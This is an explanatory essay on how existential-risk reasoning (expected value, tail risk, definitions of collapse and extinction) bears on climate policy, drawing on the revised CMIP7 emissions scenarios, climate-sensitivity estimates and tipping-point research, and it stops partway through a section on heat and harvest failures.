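# Extinction and Civilisational Collapse in Climate Policy: How Existential-Risk Methods Change Priorities

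## Existential risk, collapse and the climate decisions they bear on

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential-risk research is the academic study of what causes such risks, how likely they are and how to lower them. Much of its literature covers nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. Researchers in the field disagree about how much attention climate change should get. Some hold that warming cannot plausibly end humanity and leave the subject to other researchers, while others think the worst cases have had far too little study. The dispute matters because a government or foundation that adopts the field's methods may spend its climate money differently, or spend it on something else.

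*Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) traces worries about human extinction back to the nineteenth century, but the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom first formalised the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover. He called dangers existential if they are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He listed moderate global warming among the endurable dangers, alongside economic recessions, but put runaway warming, of the kind that may have happened on Venus, last in a list of extinction scenarios ranked roughly by probability.

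In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should treat reducing existential risk as a dominant aim. *The Precipice* (2020), written for general readers by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, calls safeguarding humanity's future the defining challenge of the present age. In Beard and Torres's view, the earliest work reflected transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits, and the work that followed reflected longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future are a key moral priority. More recently, researchers have brought in methods from disaster studies and environmental science. Much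 of the work on climate catastrophe belongs to this later strand, and some of it sharply criticises the field's original definitions.

### How the field counts

Most of the field's reasoning uses expected value, which is the sum of every possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that present policy leaves a 90% chance that climate change kills 10 million people this century, a 9% chance that it kills 50 million and a 1% chance that it kills 2 billion, about a quarter of everyone alive. The expected toll is 9 million plus 4.5 million plus 20 million, or 33.5 million deaths, more than three times the toll of the most likely outcome. Nearly 60% of the expected toll comes from the 1% case, which is an example of tail risk, the risk from outcomes far from the most likely one.

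A ministry might have enough money for only one of two measures. Heat warnings and clinics would cut the death toll in the most likely case from 10 million to 8 million and change nothing else, saving an expected 1.8 million lives. A programme against simultaneous harvest failures would not help in the most likely case, but it would halve the chance of the 2-billion case from 1% to 0.5% and make the 50-million case half a percentage point more likely. That would save an expected 9.75 million lives. The harvest programme saves far more lives on these numbers, but the result depends heavily on the 1% estimate. If the true chance of the worst case is below about 1 in 540, heat warnings and clinics save more, and nobody can distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 540 with much confidence for an event without precedent.

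Climate change is a natural candidate for this sort of attention. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, a call for research on the worst cases, point out that temperature rise has a fat tail, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls off so slowly that they can dominate an average. Damage probably grows faster than temperature, which makes the tail of damage larger still. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, likewise places much of the existential risk from climate change in the worst-case possibilities. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview from March 2020, he gives an instance that anyone reading climate policy will run into. A policy "to keep warming below 3 °C" typically means a policy that keeps the median below 3 °C. If the climate proves more sensitive than expected, the same policy could bring 5 °C. (Scientists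 have since narrowed the likely range of sensitivity, so 5 °C under such a policy now looks less probable than it did when Ord was speaking. The difference between a median and a ceiling remains.)

Besides attending to tails, existential-risk researchers give extra weight to unrecoverable outcomes, those that later generations could not undo, because these also take away everything that would have come afterwards. The ministry's calculation counts 2 billion deaths the same whether recovery or permanent ruin follows, while Bostrom considers permanent ruin much worse. His rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers the rule as an aid to setting priorities and accepts that people have other moral ends.

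The field also compares dangers that are normally handled by separate ministries and studied in separate journals. It puts them on one scale, usually the chance of existential catastrophe within a century. The review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists Ord's estimates, including about 1 in 1,000 for climate change and about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Such figures are personal judgements. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the evidence, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord claims only that they are the right order of magnitude, and that some guesswork is unavoidable.

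### Two different decisions

These methods can inform two decisions that people often confuse. The first is how a funder or government divides money, research and political effort between climate change and other problems, such as pandemics, nuclear arms and malaria. The second is which climate measures to fund.

The methods can push these decisions in opposite directions. A funder who accepts Ord's figures and cares only about existential catastrophe would move the next million from climate to pandemics, provided that a million buys a similar proportional cut in either risk. With a fixed climate budget, the same funder would spend more of it on the worst cases, such as on research into abrupt change or food reserves for years in which several harvests fail together. Someone can consistently think that climate change deserves a smaller share of the world's attention and that climate policy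 should give more weight to the worst cases.

A low existential probability also does not settle what share of funding climate change should get from a funder who counts deaths of every kind, because the figure of 1 in 1,000 leaves out deaths in catastrophes that fall short of existential. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord thinks climate change is much more likely to cause a catastrophe of this lesser kind than an existential one, and it could leave humanity more vulnerable to other existential risks.

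Considering unlikely, extreme outcomes can also change how a single measure is judged. Stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering, would cool the planet by adding particles to the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Kemp and colleagues cite an analysis in which its median outcome may be better than the warming it offsets but its worst outcome may be worse, because an interruption would bring the suppressed warming back abruptly. An official who ranks policies by their median result could approve the scheme, while one who ranks them by their worst result (the minimax criterion, which Kemp and colleagues consider well suited to deep uncertainty) could reject it on the same evidence.

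### Naming the outcome

Decision-makers must say which outcome they mean before any of this arithmetic can start, and in climate debates they often haven't. Kemp and colleagues complain that unclear terms undermine the discussion, and that nobody has conclusively defined even "catastrophic climate change". *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches, 2023) opens with David Attenborough's warning to the 2018 UN climate conference about the collapse of civilisations and the extinction of much of the natural world. The extinction he warned of is mostly of other species, and the collapse need not be permanent, but a listener could easily think he had predicted the end of humanity.

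The table sets the main candidates side by side.

| Outcome | What would have to happen | Recovery | Definition from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nobody survives | Impossible | Kemp and colleagues |
| Unrecovered collapse | The world loses much of its economic and technological capability | Never comes | Bostrom |
| Global catastrophe | The world loses 25% of its people and critical systems such as food suffer severe disruption, within years or decades | May follow | Kemp and colleagues |
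| Global decimation | The world loses 10% or more of its people, with the same disruption and time frame | May follow | Kemp and colleagues |
| Global collapse | Societies everywhere lose the capacity to provide food, housing and security | Difficult | Steel and colleagues |
| Widespread collapse | Many societies collapse; some large industrial ones survive amid scarcity | Difficult | Steel and colleagues |
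| Local collapse | Certain vulnerable states collapse while wealthier ones stay stable | Difficult | Steel and colleagues |

Only extinction and unrecovered collapse are existential catastrophes in Bostrom's and Ord's sense. Ord explicitly excludes "new dark ages", though they would be terrible. Usage varies even within the field. The University of Cambridge, introducing its own centre in *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, defines an existential risk more narrowly, as one that threatens the existence of the species.

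With a little over 8 billion people alive, the thresholds of 10% and 25% come to roughly 800 million and 2 billion deaths. Kemp and colleagues chose 10% to mark a loss that has a precedent and 25% to mark one that has none, and they concede that the numbers are partly arbitrary. The 1918 influenza reached neither threshold, killing between 1% and 5% of the world's people by the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh collects. Other authors set a far lower threshold for a global catastrophic risk. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Covid-19, for which Ord gives a toll of more than 25 million, exceeds that threshold but would have had to be some thirty times deadlier to reach 10%. What it means to call climate change a "global catastrophic risk" therefore depends on whose threshold the writer is using.

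Collapse is a different kind of measure from a death toll. Several small states could collapse without the world losing anything near 10% of its people, and a series of famines could kill 10% without any rich state collapsing. Steel and colleagues define collapse as a steep decline in a society's material and organisational capacity to perform essential functions, one that hurts most of the population and is hard to reverse. The fall of an incompetent government does not qualify if a competent one could restore services, because in a collapse the means to do so are gone. Steel and colleagues draw their three scales of collapse from earlier philosophical writing. The widespread kind comes from Tim Mulgan's "broken world", in which large industrial societies persist but hold lotteries to decide who will live when food or water runs short.

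A global collapse is an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovers, and the claim that it would not recover needs its own argument. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation. One possible reason they might not, given in his 2002 paper, is that survivors would lack the easily reached coal, oil and minerals that their ancestors used. Kemp and colleagues add what they call a latent risk, that warming might do damage which is manageable in stable times but would cripple recovery from a separate disaster such as a nuclear war.

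### Why *Climate Endgame* drops the usual definition

Kemp and colleagues set aside the standard definition of existential risk, a lasting and significant loss of long-term human potential, because they find it deeply ambiguous. To apply it, a researcher must first know what humanity's potential is, which requires society to discuss and specify its long-term values. Kemp and colleagues would welcome that discussion, but researchers can trace how warming might lead to mass death without waiting for it.

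Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. A peaceful, well-fed world that stayed a little above today's technology for as long as the Earth remained habitable would fall into this class, though many people would call it a success. Whether a given climate policy raises or lowers existential risk could then depend on a view about space settlement, which no climate model can supply. Philosophers sympathetic to the concept have not settled how to define it either. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value. The choice matters for warming, which might make a good future much less likely without making it impossible.

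Death tolls with a time frame are far easier to study, but the 25% threshold does not measure whether the survivors recover, which a decision-maker may care about. Existential-risk researchers argue for giving existential risks extra weight because the loss would be permanent. Someone appraising a policy will usually need to know both the size of the loss and whether it lasts, and should record them separately.

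### Is a 3 °C world an existential catastrophe?

Kemp and colleagues define "extreme climate change" as warming of 3 °C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100, partly because this far exceeds internationally agreed targets and partly because self-amplifying changes might by then make it impossible to halt warming at that level.

Steel and colleagues regard local collapse as a serious concern once warming passes 2 °C, when frequent wave-driven flooding could spoil the fresh water of atoll nations such as the Maldives and Kiribati and leave them uninhabitable. Definitions of existential risk that consider only humanity as a whole leave out this threat to the existence of particular peoples. Above 3 °C, they write, heat would endanger the habitability of tropical and subtropical regions across the globe, while drought could reduce food production in North America and Europe, so widespread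 collapse no longer seems far-fetched to them. They tie global collapse to a rough threshold of 4 °C but assign it no probability. Their arguments about local and widespread collapse likewise show only that these are plausible.

Kemp and colleagues define the 10% and 25% losses but do not estimate how likely either would be at 3 °C. On extinction, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both judge the direct risk from climate change to be very low, and he himself thinks extinction is a very high bar even for several threats acting together. Kemp and colleagues reply that the extreme cases remain dangerously underexplored. That is a reason to do more research and to be somewhat cautious about calling the risk "very low", but it does not show how 3 °C of warming could lead to extinction. So at the same temperature, the answer ranges from "yes" for some countries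 to "very probably not" for the species.

How dangerous warming becomes depends on the state of society as well as the temperature. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, think that 3 °C could be entirely manageable in a world with adaptive technology, cooperation between states, equality and trusted institutions, and catastrophic in one full of conflict, inequality and autonomous weapons. They regard "is climate change an existential risk?" as the wrong question, because a yes or no cannot express likelihood and because climate change has many different impacts on people who are not equally vulnerable. They propose that researchers specify what is under threat, whether humanity or global industrial society, and then ask how much climate change adds to the total danger it faces in a given scenario.

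Arguments go wrong when they start with one row of the table and end with another. A collapse is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if it is global and permanent, and the special priority given to existential risks depends on both conditions. A common argument is that societies will collapse at 3 °C, that the collapse of civilisation is an existential risk, and that preventing 3 °C therefore deserves priority over nearly everything else, as existential risks do. The first claim is defensible for atoll states, but their collapse would not be global. The argument therefore fails to justify preventing 3 °C, though there may be other excellent reasons to do so, including what that warming would do to the Maldives.

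The same mistake can just as easily be made in the other direction, by arguing that warming can wait because it will not make the Earth uninhabitable and so is not an existential risk. Beard and Kemp call this attribution substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of the hard one. Their two examples are Ord's use of an uninhabitable Earth as a stand-in for existential risk and MacAskill's use of the impossibility of farming as a stand-in for the collapse of civilisation. People could still live and farm on an Earth that had lost a quarter of its population.

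To help avoid both errors, whoever writes a climate appraisal should state at the top which outcome it concerns, over what area and period, and whether recovery is possible. Before signing, they should check that the conclusion is still about that outcome.

### The scale of ordinary harms

Most of climate change's effects on people are less severe than any outcome in the table. These ordinary harms are the deaths, illness, poverty and losses that climate change causes without ending or permanently crippling civilisation. They belong in any comparison with unlikely, extreme outcomes because they are much more certain.

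At the start of the 2020s, about 30 million people lived in places with a mean annual temperature above 29 °C, chiefly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Kemp and colleagues project that this number will reach around 2 billion by 2070 if emissions and population growth follow a medium-high path. They also cite a projection from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, that 50% to 75% of the world's people could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century. Those projections date from 2022 and count people in danger. How many would die depends on cooling, health care, working conditions and the chance to move. A careless reader could make the error described above and take the 2 billion as a projection of deaths, because it equals the 25% threshold for a global catastrophe.

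Food is the other large concern. In the four top maize-producing regions, the chance of losing more than a tenth of production in any given year rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C, according to a study that Kemp and colleagues cite. When grain reserves and trade can cover such a shortfall, it causes ordinary harm through higher prices and more hunger among the poor, but when they cannot, it may start a collapse.

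## Estimating how likely extreme warming is

The 86% chance of a large maize shortfall applies only if the world warms by 4 °C, so anyone who uses the figure also needs to know how likely 4 °C is. In their May 2026 essay *On the death of RCP8.5*, the climate scientists Hausfather, Peters and Forster name three things that nobody knows precisely: how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much carbon dioxide will stay in the air, and how strongly the climate will respond. In the hottest outcomes, all three turn out to be high.

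### Emissions

Nobody can forecast a century of emissions, so climate modellers use emissions scenarios. Each scenario is a possible path of future emissions, based on assumptions about population, technology and policy, with no probability attached. RCP8.5 was the highest scenario in common use for more than a decade, and modellers later updated it as SSP5-8.5. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. According to Carbon Brief's *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*, the IPCC's 2021 report projected 4.4 °C of warming by 2081–2100 under SSP5-8.5, with a very likely range of 3.3 °C to 5.7 °C.

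Many people treated RCP8.5 as a forecast and called it "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues partly blame this on poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The modellers had meant it as a bad case even for a world without new climate policy, and had picked it from around the 90th percentile of such scenarios.

In April 2026 the scientists who design scenarios for the next IPCC report dropped SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge that emissions that high "have become implausible", given the cost of renewables, the introduction of climate policies and the recent trend in emissions. Their new top scenario, High, is meant to be "as high as plausible". In it, nationalism revives, governments abandon their climate policies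 and clean technology stops getting cheaper. People burn far more fossil fuel than today's known, profitable deposits contain, though less than geologists think exists in total.

In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the finished scenarios through 841 versions of a simple climate model called FaIR. Together, these versions match the IPCC's view of how uncertain the climate's response is. The table gives his results for four of the seven new scenarios and for the highest of the old scenarios.

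| Scenario | Climate policy | CO2 emitted 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100, median (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (dropped) | None | 7,600 | 4.6 °C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | Governments roll back existing policies | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | The policies of 2025 stay in place | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-low | As Medium until 2040, then cuts to net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
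| Low | Rapid cuts to keep warming likely below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |

The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, stresses in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still pass 4 °C by 2100 under the High scenario. The chance of this under the Medium scenario is about 3%.

President Trump presented the change as an admission that the UN's projections had been wrong. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, calls the change normal, since modellers have written new scenarios for every round of simulations since the late 1990s. A more serious disagreement is about why the old scenario became implausible.

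The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks RCP8.5 was never sound. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he compares it to extrapolating a teenager's growth spurt. His son grew from 5 feet to 6 between the ages of 12 and 16, and at that rate would have been 9 feet tall at 28. The American Enterprise Institute's *the battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters* makes the same case by noting that coal use per person grows sixfold by 2100 in the storyline behind SSP5-8.5, although it has been flat over the long term.

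Hausfather and colleagues agree that RCP8.5 was never likely, but they also think the world has made real progress. The average scenario without new climate policy led to about 3.5 °C of warming in 2100, and current policies lead to about 2.8 °C in their preliminary runs. Progress on policy and technology would then account for about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between RCP8.5 and the present path. The 0.7 °C is uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened without that progress. But before the 2015 Paris Agreement, the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker had put warming at 3.5 °C and 3.6 °C, so it is hard to believe that the true figure is zero. Policy's share is harder to separate from technology's, because subsidies in Germany and Japan helped make solar power cheap.

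This dispute matters less than it seems for estimating the remaining danger, because both sides think SSP5-8.5 is out of reach and neither treats High as the expected path. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, warns that people will now misuse High as a baseline, as they did RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues similarly warn that nobody should consider Medium the "most likely" scenario.

The revision also affects older results that used SSP3-7.0, previously the second-highest scenario. Pielke, in *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP*, counts it among the scenarios that the committee declared implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues name only SSP5-8.5 when they use that word, but SSP3-7.0 does lie above their new range, with 5,140 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 3.7 °C of warming in Hausfather's runs. Kemp and colleagues used SSP3-7.0 to project that around 2 billion people will live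 in extreme heat by 2070. The revision weakens this projection less than it would a later one, because they assumed 2.8 °C of warming by about 2070 and the High scenario reaches 3 °C in the 2080s. However, the path they called "medium-high" is now nearer to a worst case.

Van Vuuren and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, because that would take subjective judgements on which the field doesn't agree. A decision-maker who wants an overall chance of extreme warming has to choose the probabilities. In an invented example, High has a probability of 10%, Medium 50% and the lower paths 40%. Hausfather finds that the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 is about 60% under High and 25% under Medium. If the chance is zero under the lower paths, the overall chance is 6% plus 12.5%, or about 18%. Raising the probability of High to 30% and cutting that of the lower paths to 20% increases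 the overall chance to about 30%.

The scenarios also leave out all the harm that warming does to farming, energy use and economic growth, which matters for anyone studying collapse. Other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate that harm and would otherwise count it twice. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the omission matters most for the high scenarios. The emissions in High are calculated as if warming of more than 3 °C had none of these effects.

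### The carbon cycle

Plants, soils and oceans absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit. Warming may weaken this absorption or add new sources of carbon. Kemp and colleagues list carbon losses from drought and fire in the Amazon, signs that natural absorption is slowing, and thawing permafrost, which releases carbon dioxide and methane. If these effects are strong, the same emissions will leave more carbon dioxide in the air.

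Earlier rounds of modelling mostly hid this uncertainty. For each scenario, modellers gave every climate model the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so the results differed only because the models respond differently to the same amount of gas. In the new round, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling groups to start from emissions, where their models can, and calculate the concentrations from them. They expect this to widen the range of results. The change covers only carbon dioxide, so methane from thawing permafrost still won't feed back into the simulations.

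Pielke expects political pressure on scientists to restore the old high projections by other means, such as revising estimates of the carbon cycle or climate sensitivity, though he accepts that such revisions may be scientifically justified. The switch to emissions is a poor example of such pressure, because modellers had published the case for it by 2024, before the final, lower emissions figures existed, and because it fixes a known gap. Hausfather's figures in the table already allow for some uncertainty in the carbon cycle, though a simple model may miss abrupt changes.

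### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In the IPCC's 2021 report, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) gives a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 °C to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 °C to 5 °C. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

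The very likely range leaves about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C, though people often read the top of such a range as a maximum. Forster and colleagues have only medium confidence in that upper limit, compared with high confidence in the lower one. They still narrowed the range considerably. According to *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, the IPCC's previous report, in 2013, allowed up to a 10% chance that sensitivity exceeds 6 °C.

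The distribution leans towards high values because scientists calculate sensitivity by dividing by an uncertain number. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.93 extra watts per square metre. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, and warming stops when the extra radiation balances the extra trapping, so:

sensitivity = 3.93 ÷ (extra watts per square metre radiated for each degree of warming)

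Forster and colleagues used the physics of clouds, water vapour, ice and other feedbacks to estimate the divisor at 1.16, with a very likely range of 0.65 either side, from 0.51 to 1.81. The central value gives a sensitivity of 3.4 °C. The high end of the range lowers that by 1.2 °C, to 2.2 °C, while the low end raises it by 4.3 °C, to 7.7 °C. As the divisor approaches zero, the sensitivity grows without limit.

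Other evidence removes much of this long upper tail. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, a 2020 review by Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, finds that the last ice age provides the strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C. If sensitivity were that high, the planet should have cooled more than it did. The warming measured since the nineteenth century is a weaker guide to the upper end. Forster and colleagues expect the pattern of surface warming to change over the coming decades so that clouds amplify warming more, which means the climate could respond more strongly than its moderate response so far suggests. Combining the evidence, Sherwood and colleagues estimate a 66% range of 2.6 °C to 3.9 °C and a 5–95% range of 2.3 °C to 4.7 °C.

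Newer work gives a slightly lower estimate. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, compared climate models with satellite measurements of ice and liquid water in clouds. As the air warms, cloud ice turns to liquid, which makes clouds more reflective and so slows the warming. The models start with too little cloud ice, so they underestimate this effect. After correcting for it, Zhou and colleagues get a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2.5 °C to 3.7 °C and a very likely range of 2.2 °C to 4.5 °C. Their correction uses a relationship across only eight models, and Forster and colleagues thought this general method too immature to rely on heavily. The result is a reason to lower the upper end of the IPCC's range slightly, but not to replace the range.

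Kemp and colleagues write that there "remains an 18% probability" of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, citing the IPCC's 2021 report. The passage in which Forster and colleagues combine the evidence contains no such figure, and their ranges imply a lower one. If the probability outside each range splits evenly between the two ends, the chance is about 17% above 4 °C and 5% above 5 °C, so the chance above 4.5 °C lies between those, at about 9% if the curve falls smoothly. The main calculation by Sherwood and colleagues gives about 7% by the same method, and Zhou and colleagues' range gives 5%. A probability near 18% fits the most pessimistic of Sherwood and colleagues' robustness tests, in which the 66% range reaches up to 4.5 °C. But as a summary of the IPCC's view, 18% is about double what it should be, and an expected-value calculation that starts from it will roughly double the weight of the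 worst cases.

### From sensitivity to degrees of warming

Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming. The long-run warming from carbon dioxide alone is therefore:

warming = sensitivity × log2(concentration ÷ 280)

Here 280 parts per million (ppm) is the concentration before industrialisation, and the logarithm is the number of doublings since then. At 700 ppm, that number is log2(2.5), or 1.32. A sensitivity of 3 °C then gives about 4.0 °C of warming, and a sensitivity of 5 °C gives 6.6 °C.

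Both figures are for long-run warming. Not all of it would have happened by 2100, even if the concentration reached 700 ppm by then, because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm and slows warming at the surface. Scientists measure the quicker response by the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Forster and colleagues put it at 1.8 °C, with a very likely range of 1.2 °C to 2.4 °C. Using 1.8 °C in the formula gives roughly 2.4 °C of warming at 700 ppm, and using the top of that range gives 3.2 °C. The full long-run warming would come only if the concentration stayed at 700 ppm for centuries, but natural sinks would slowly lower it if emissions stopped. Actual warming also depends on methane and other gases, and on the particles in polluted air, most of which cool the planet.

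In *Climate Shock* (2015), the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 6 °C at about 10% if greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 700 ppm of carbon dioxide. Many writers on catastrophe still quote this estimate. By the same formula, warming at that level passes 6 °C only if sensitivity is at least 6 ÷ 1.32, or 4.5 °C. Their 10% is therefore an estimate of the chance that sensitivity is that high, which Kemp and colleagues put at 18%. The IPCC's newer ranges imply 9%, so the older estimate is still reasonable for eventual warming at 700 ppm.

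Lowering concentrations reduces the chance of extreme warming proportionally more than it reduces the central estimate. At 600 ppm, a sensitivity of 3 °C gives 3.3 °C of long-run warming, about a sixth less than at 700 ppm. Passing 6 °C would then take a sensitivity of almost 5.5 °C, which has a chance below 5%, perhaps 3%, based on the IPCC's ranges. A cut in emissions that lowers median warming only modestly can therefore more than halve the chance of passing 6 °C, which affects how economists value the cut.

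Most published projections stop at 2100, so they miss much of the danger, because warming continues as long as people emit more carbon dioxide than they remove. Under the Medium scenario, the chance of passing 4 °C rises from about 3% in 2100 to 25% in 2150, and eventually to about half if emissions continue. Under the High scenario, about a fifth of Hausfather's simulations pass 5 °C by 2150, and the chance of passing 4 °C reaches about 95% by 2300. Some children born late this century will be alive in 2150. For this reason, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling groups to run every scenario to at least 2150, and some to 2500.

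### Has research neglected high warming?

Kemp and colleagues argue that worst cases are neglected, partly on the basis of text-mining by Florian Jehn and colleagues. Jehn's team counted how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming and compared the counts with how likely each level is. In 2021 they found that warming of 3 °C and above gets less coverage than its probability warrants, and in 2022 that the reports had shifted over time towards 2 °C and below. Kemp and colleagues suggest this is because of the Paris Agreement's targets and climate scientists' culture of avoiding drama.

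Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Justin Ritchie objected in 2022 that research leans towards high-emissions scenarios. They counted scenarios instead of temperatures, and found that those with the highest emissions account for a large share of the literature. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), Pielke and Ritchie had already called the misuse of outdated scenarios "pervasive and consequential", and compared it with a period in breast cancer research when erroneous studies stayed in the literature and misled later work.

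Both counts can be right, because they measure different things. A study of floods in 2050 under RCP8.5 counts as a study of an extreme scenario, even though warming in that scenario is still below 3 °C in 2050. A report that mentions 2 °C may be discussing the Paris target rather than the effects of 2 °C of warming. Jehn and colleagues also compared their text-mining counts with the probabilities of different levels of warming. Lower emissions scenarios make high warming less likely, which narrows the gap they found. Neither count shows how many researchers have studied what 4 °C of warming would do to food supplies or governments, which is the work Kemp and colleagues say is missing.

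They also reply that a sensitive climate or a weakening carbon sink could produce high warming even from moderate emissions. Hausfather's results only partly support this. Under current policies, 4 °C is possible but improbable by 2100. By 2150 it is a serious risk, even without the coal boom of SSP5-8.5. Retiring that scenario therefore weakens many studies of warming by 2100, but not the case for studying 4 °C.

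### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system changes in a self-sustaining and often irreversible way. Crossing some tipping points would add to global warming, for example by releasing carbon from permafrost or forests. Kemp and colleagues worry about a "tipping cascade", in which crossing one threshold makes it easier to cross another. They note that models often omit such feedbacks, so the percentages above probably understate the chance of extreme warming, though nobody can confidently calculate by how much.

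The most extreme suggestion is that the low clouds shading the subtropical oceans could break up. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which this happens at carbon dioxide levels the world could approach by 2100, adding about 8 °C of warming. The emissions needed to reach those levels by then now look implausible. Forster and colleagues also point out that temperature records covering the past 65 million years show no unforced jump of that size, with one possible exception about 56 million years ago, when the planet was already more than 10 °C warmer than today. That makes such a jump unlikely at the temperatures in the table, though people are adding carbon unusually fast by geological standards.

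Other tipping points would cause damage without raising the global average temperature much. The best known is a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The *Global Tipping Points Report* of 2025, by a large international group of scientists, warned that a collapse could become possible below 2 °C of warming. It also judged that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point.

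Simulations that continue past 2100 are less reassuring than those that stop there. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues reported in 2025 that the deep northern part of the Atlantic circulation eventually shuts down in every extended run they examined under SSP5-8.5, and in some runs under intermediate and low emissions. Modellers no longer consider SSP5-8.5 emissions plausible, so the runs with lower emissions now matter more. Jonathan Baker and colleagues, also in 2025, found that winds over the Southern Ocean keep a weakened circulation going in 34 models, even under extreme conditions. The two results are compatible, since a weak, shallow flow can survive after the deep northern part has stopped. The remaining flow would not help Europe much, because the heat that the Atlantic carries north falls to 20–40% of today's amount in Drijfhout and colleagues' runs. North-western Europe would cool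 sharply while the global average fell slightly, so the shutdown would appear as a small improvement in an appraisal that tracked only global temperature.

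## Tracing how warming could lead to collapse or extinction

Nobody can estimate a death toll from temperature alone. Warming could kill people directly, through heat, flooding or hunger, or indirectly, for example by setting off a war. Researchers disagree more about the indirect routes, which are harder to study.

### Heat, floods and failed harvests

*Climate change*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2023) review in detail how warming could directly cause collapse or extinction. Both consider temperatures far above what now looks plausible. Burning all the fossil fuel people could ever extract would most likely warm the world by about 7 °C, and 80,000 Hours reaches roughly 13 °C by adding the break-up of low clouds, which is disputed. If humanity could survive that much warming, it could presumably survive the direct effects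 of 4 °C.

In very humid air, sweat stops evaporating and the body can't cool itself. The usual estimate of the survivable limit is a wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of 35 °C, which would kill even a healthy person in the shade within hours. 80,000 Hours thinks that at about 6 °C of warming, warm regions could become unlivable without air conditioning and hundreds of millions of people might leave them. At 12 °C, most of the land where people now live would have at least a few days a year that are too hot to survive. At 13 °C, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in today's temperate regions.

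Cooler regions would remain habitable even then, and the warming would take decades, so 80,000 Hours doesn't expect heat alone to end the species. In hot regions, survival would depend on air conditioning, better buildings and the chance to move. The review quotes a man who lived in Dhahran, a very hot and humid city in Saudi Arabia, and became nocturnal in summer to avoid the heat, but a farm labourer paid by the day may not be able to choose their hours. Cooling can also fail when people most need it. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that wrecks the power supply shortly before a deadly heatwave.

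Exposure to a hazard does not always lead to death, so the projection that 50% to 75% of the world's people could face life-threatening heat by 2100 is not a forecast of deaths. Even the present toll is uncertain, since Kemp and colleagues report that estimates of heat deaths in the United States are systematically too low.

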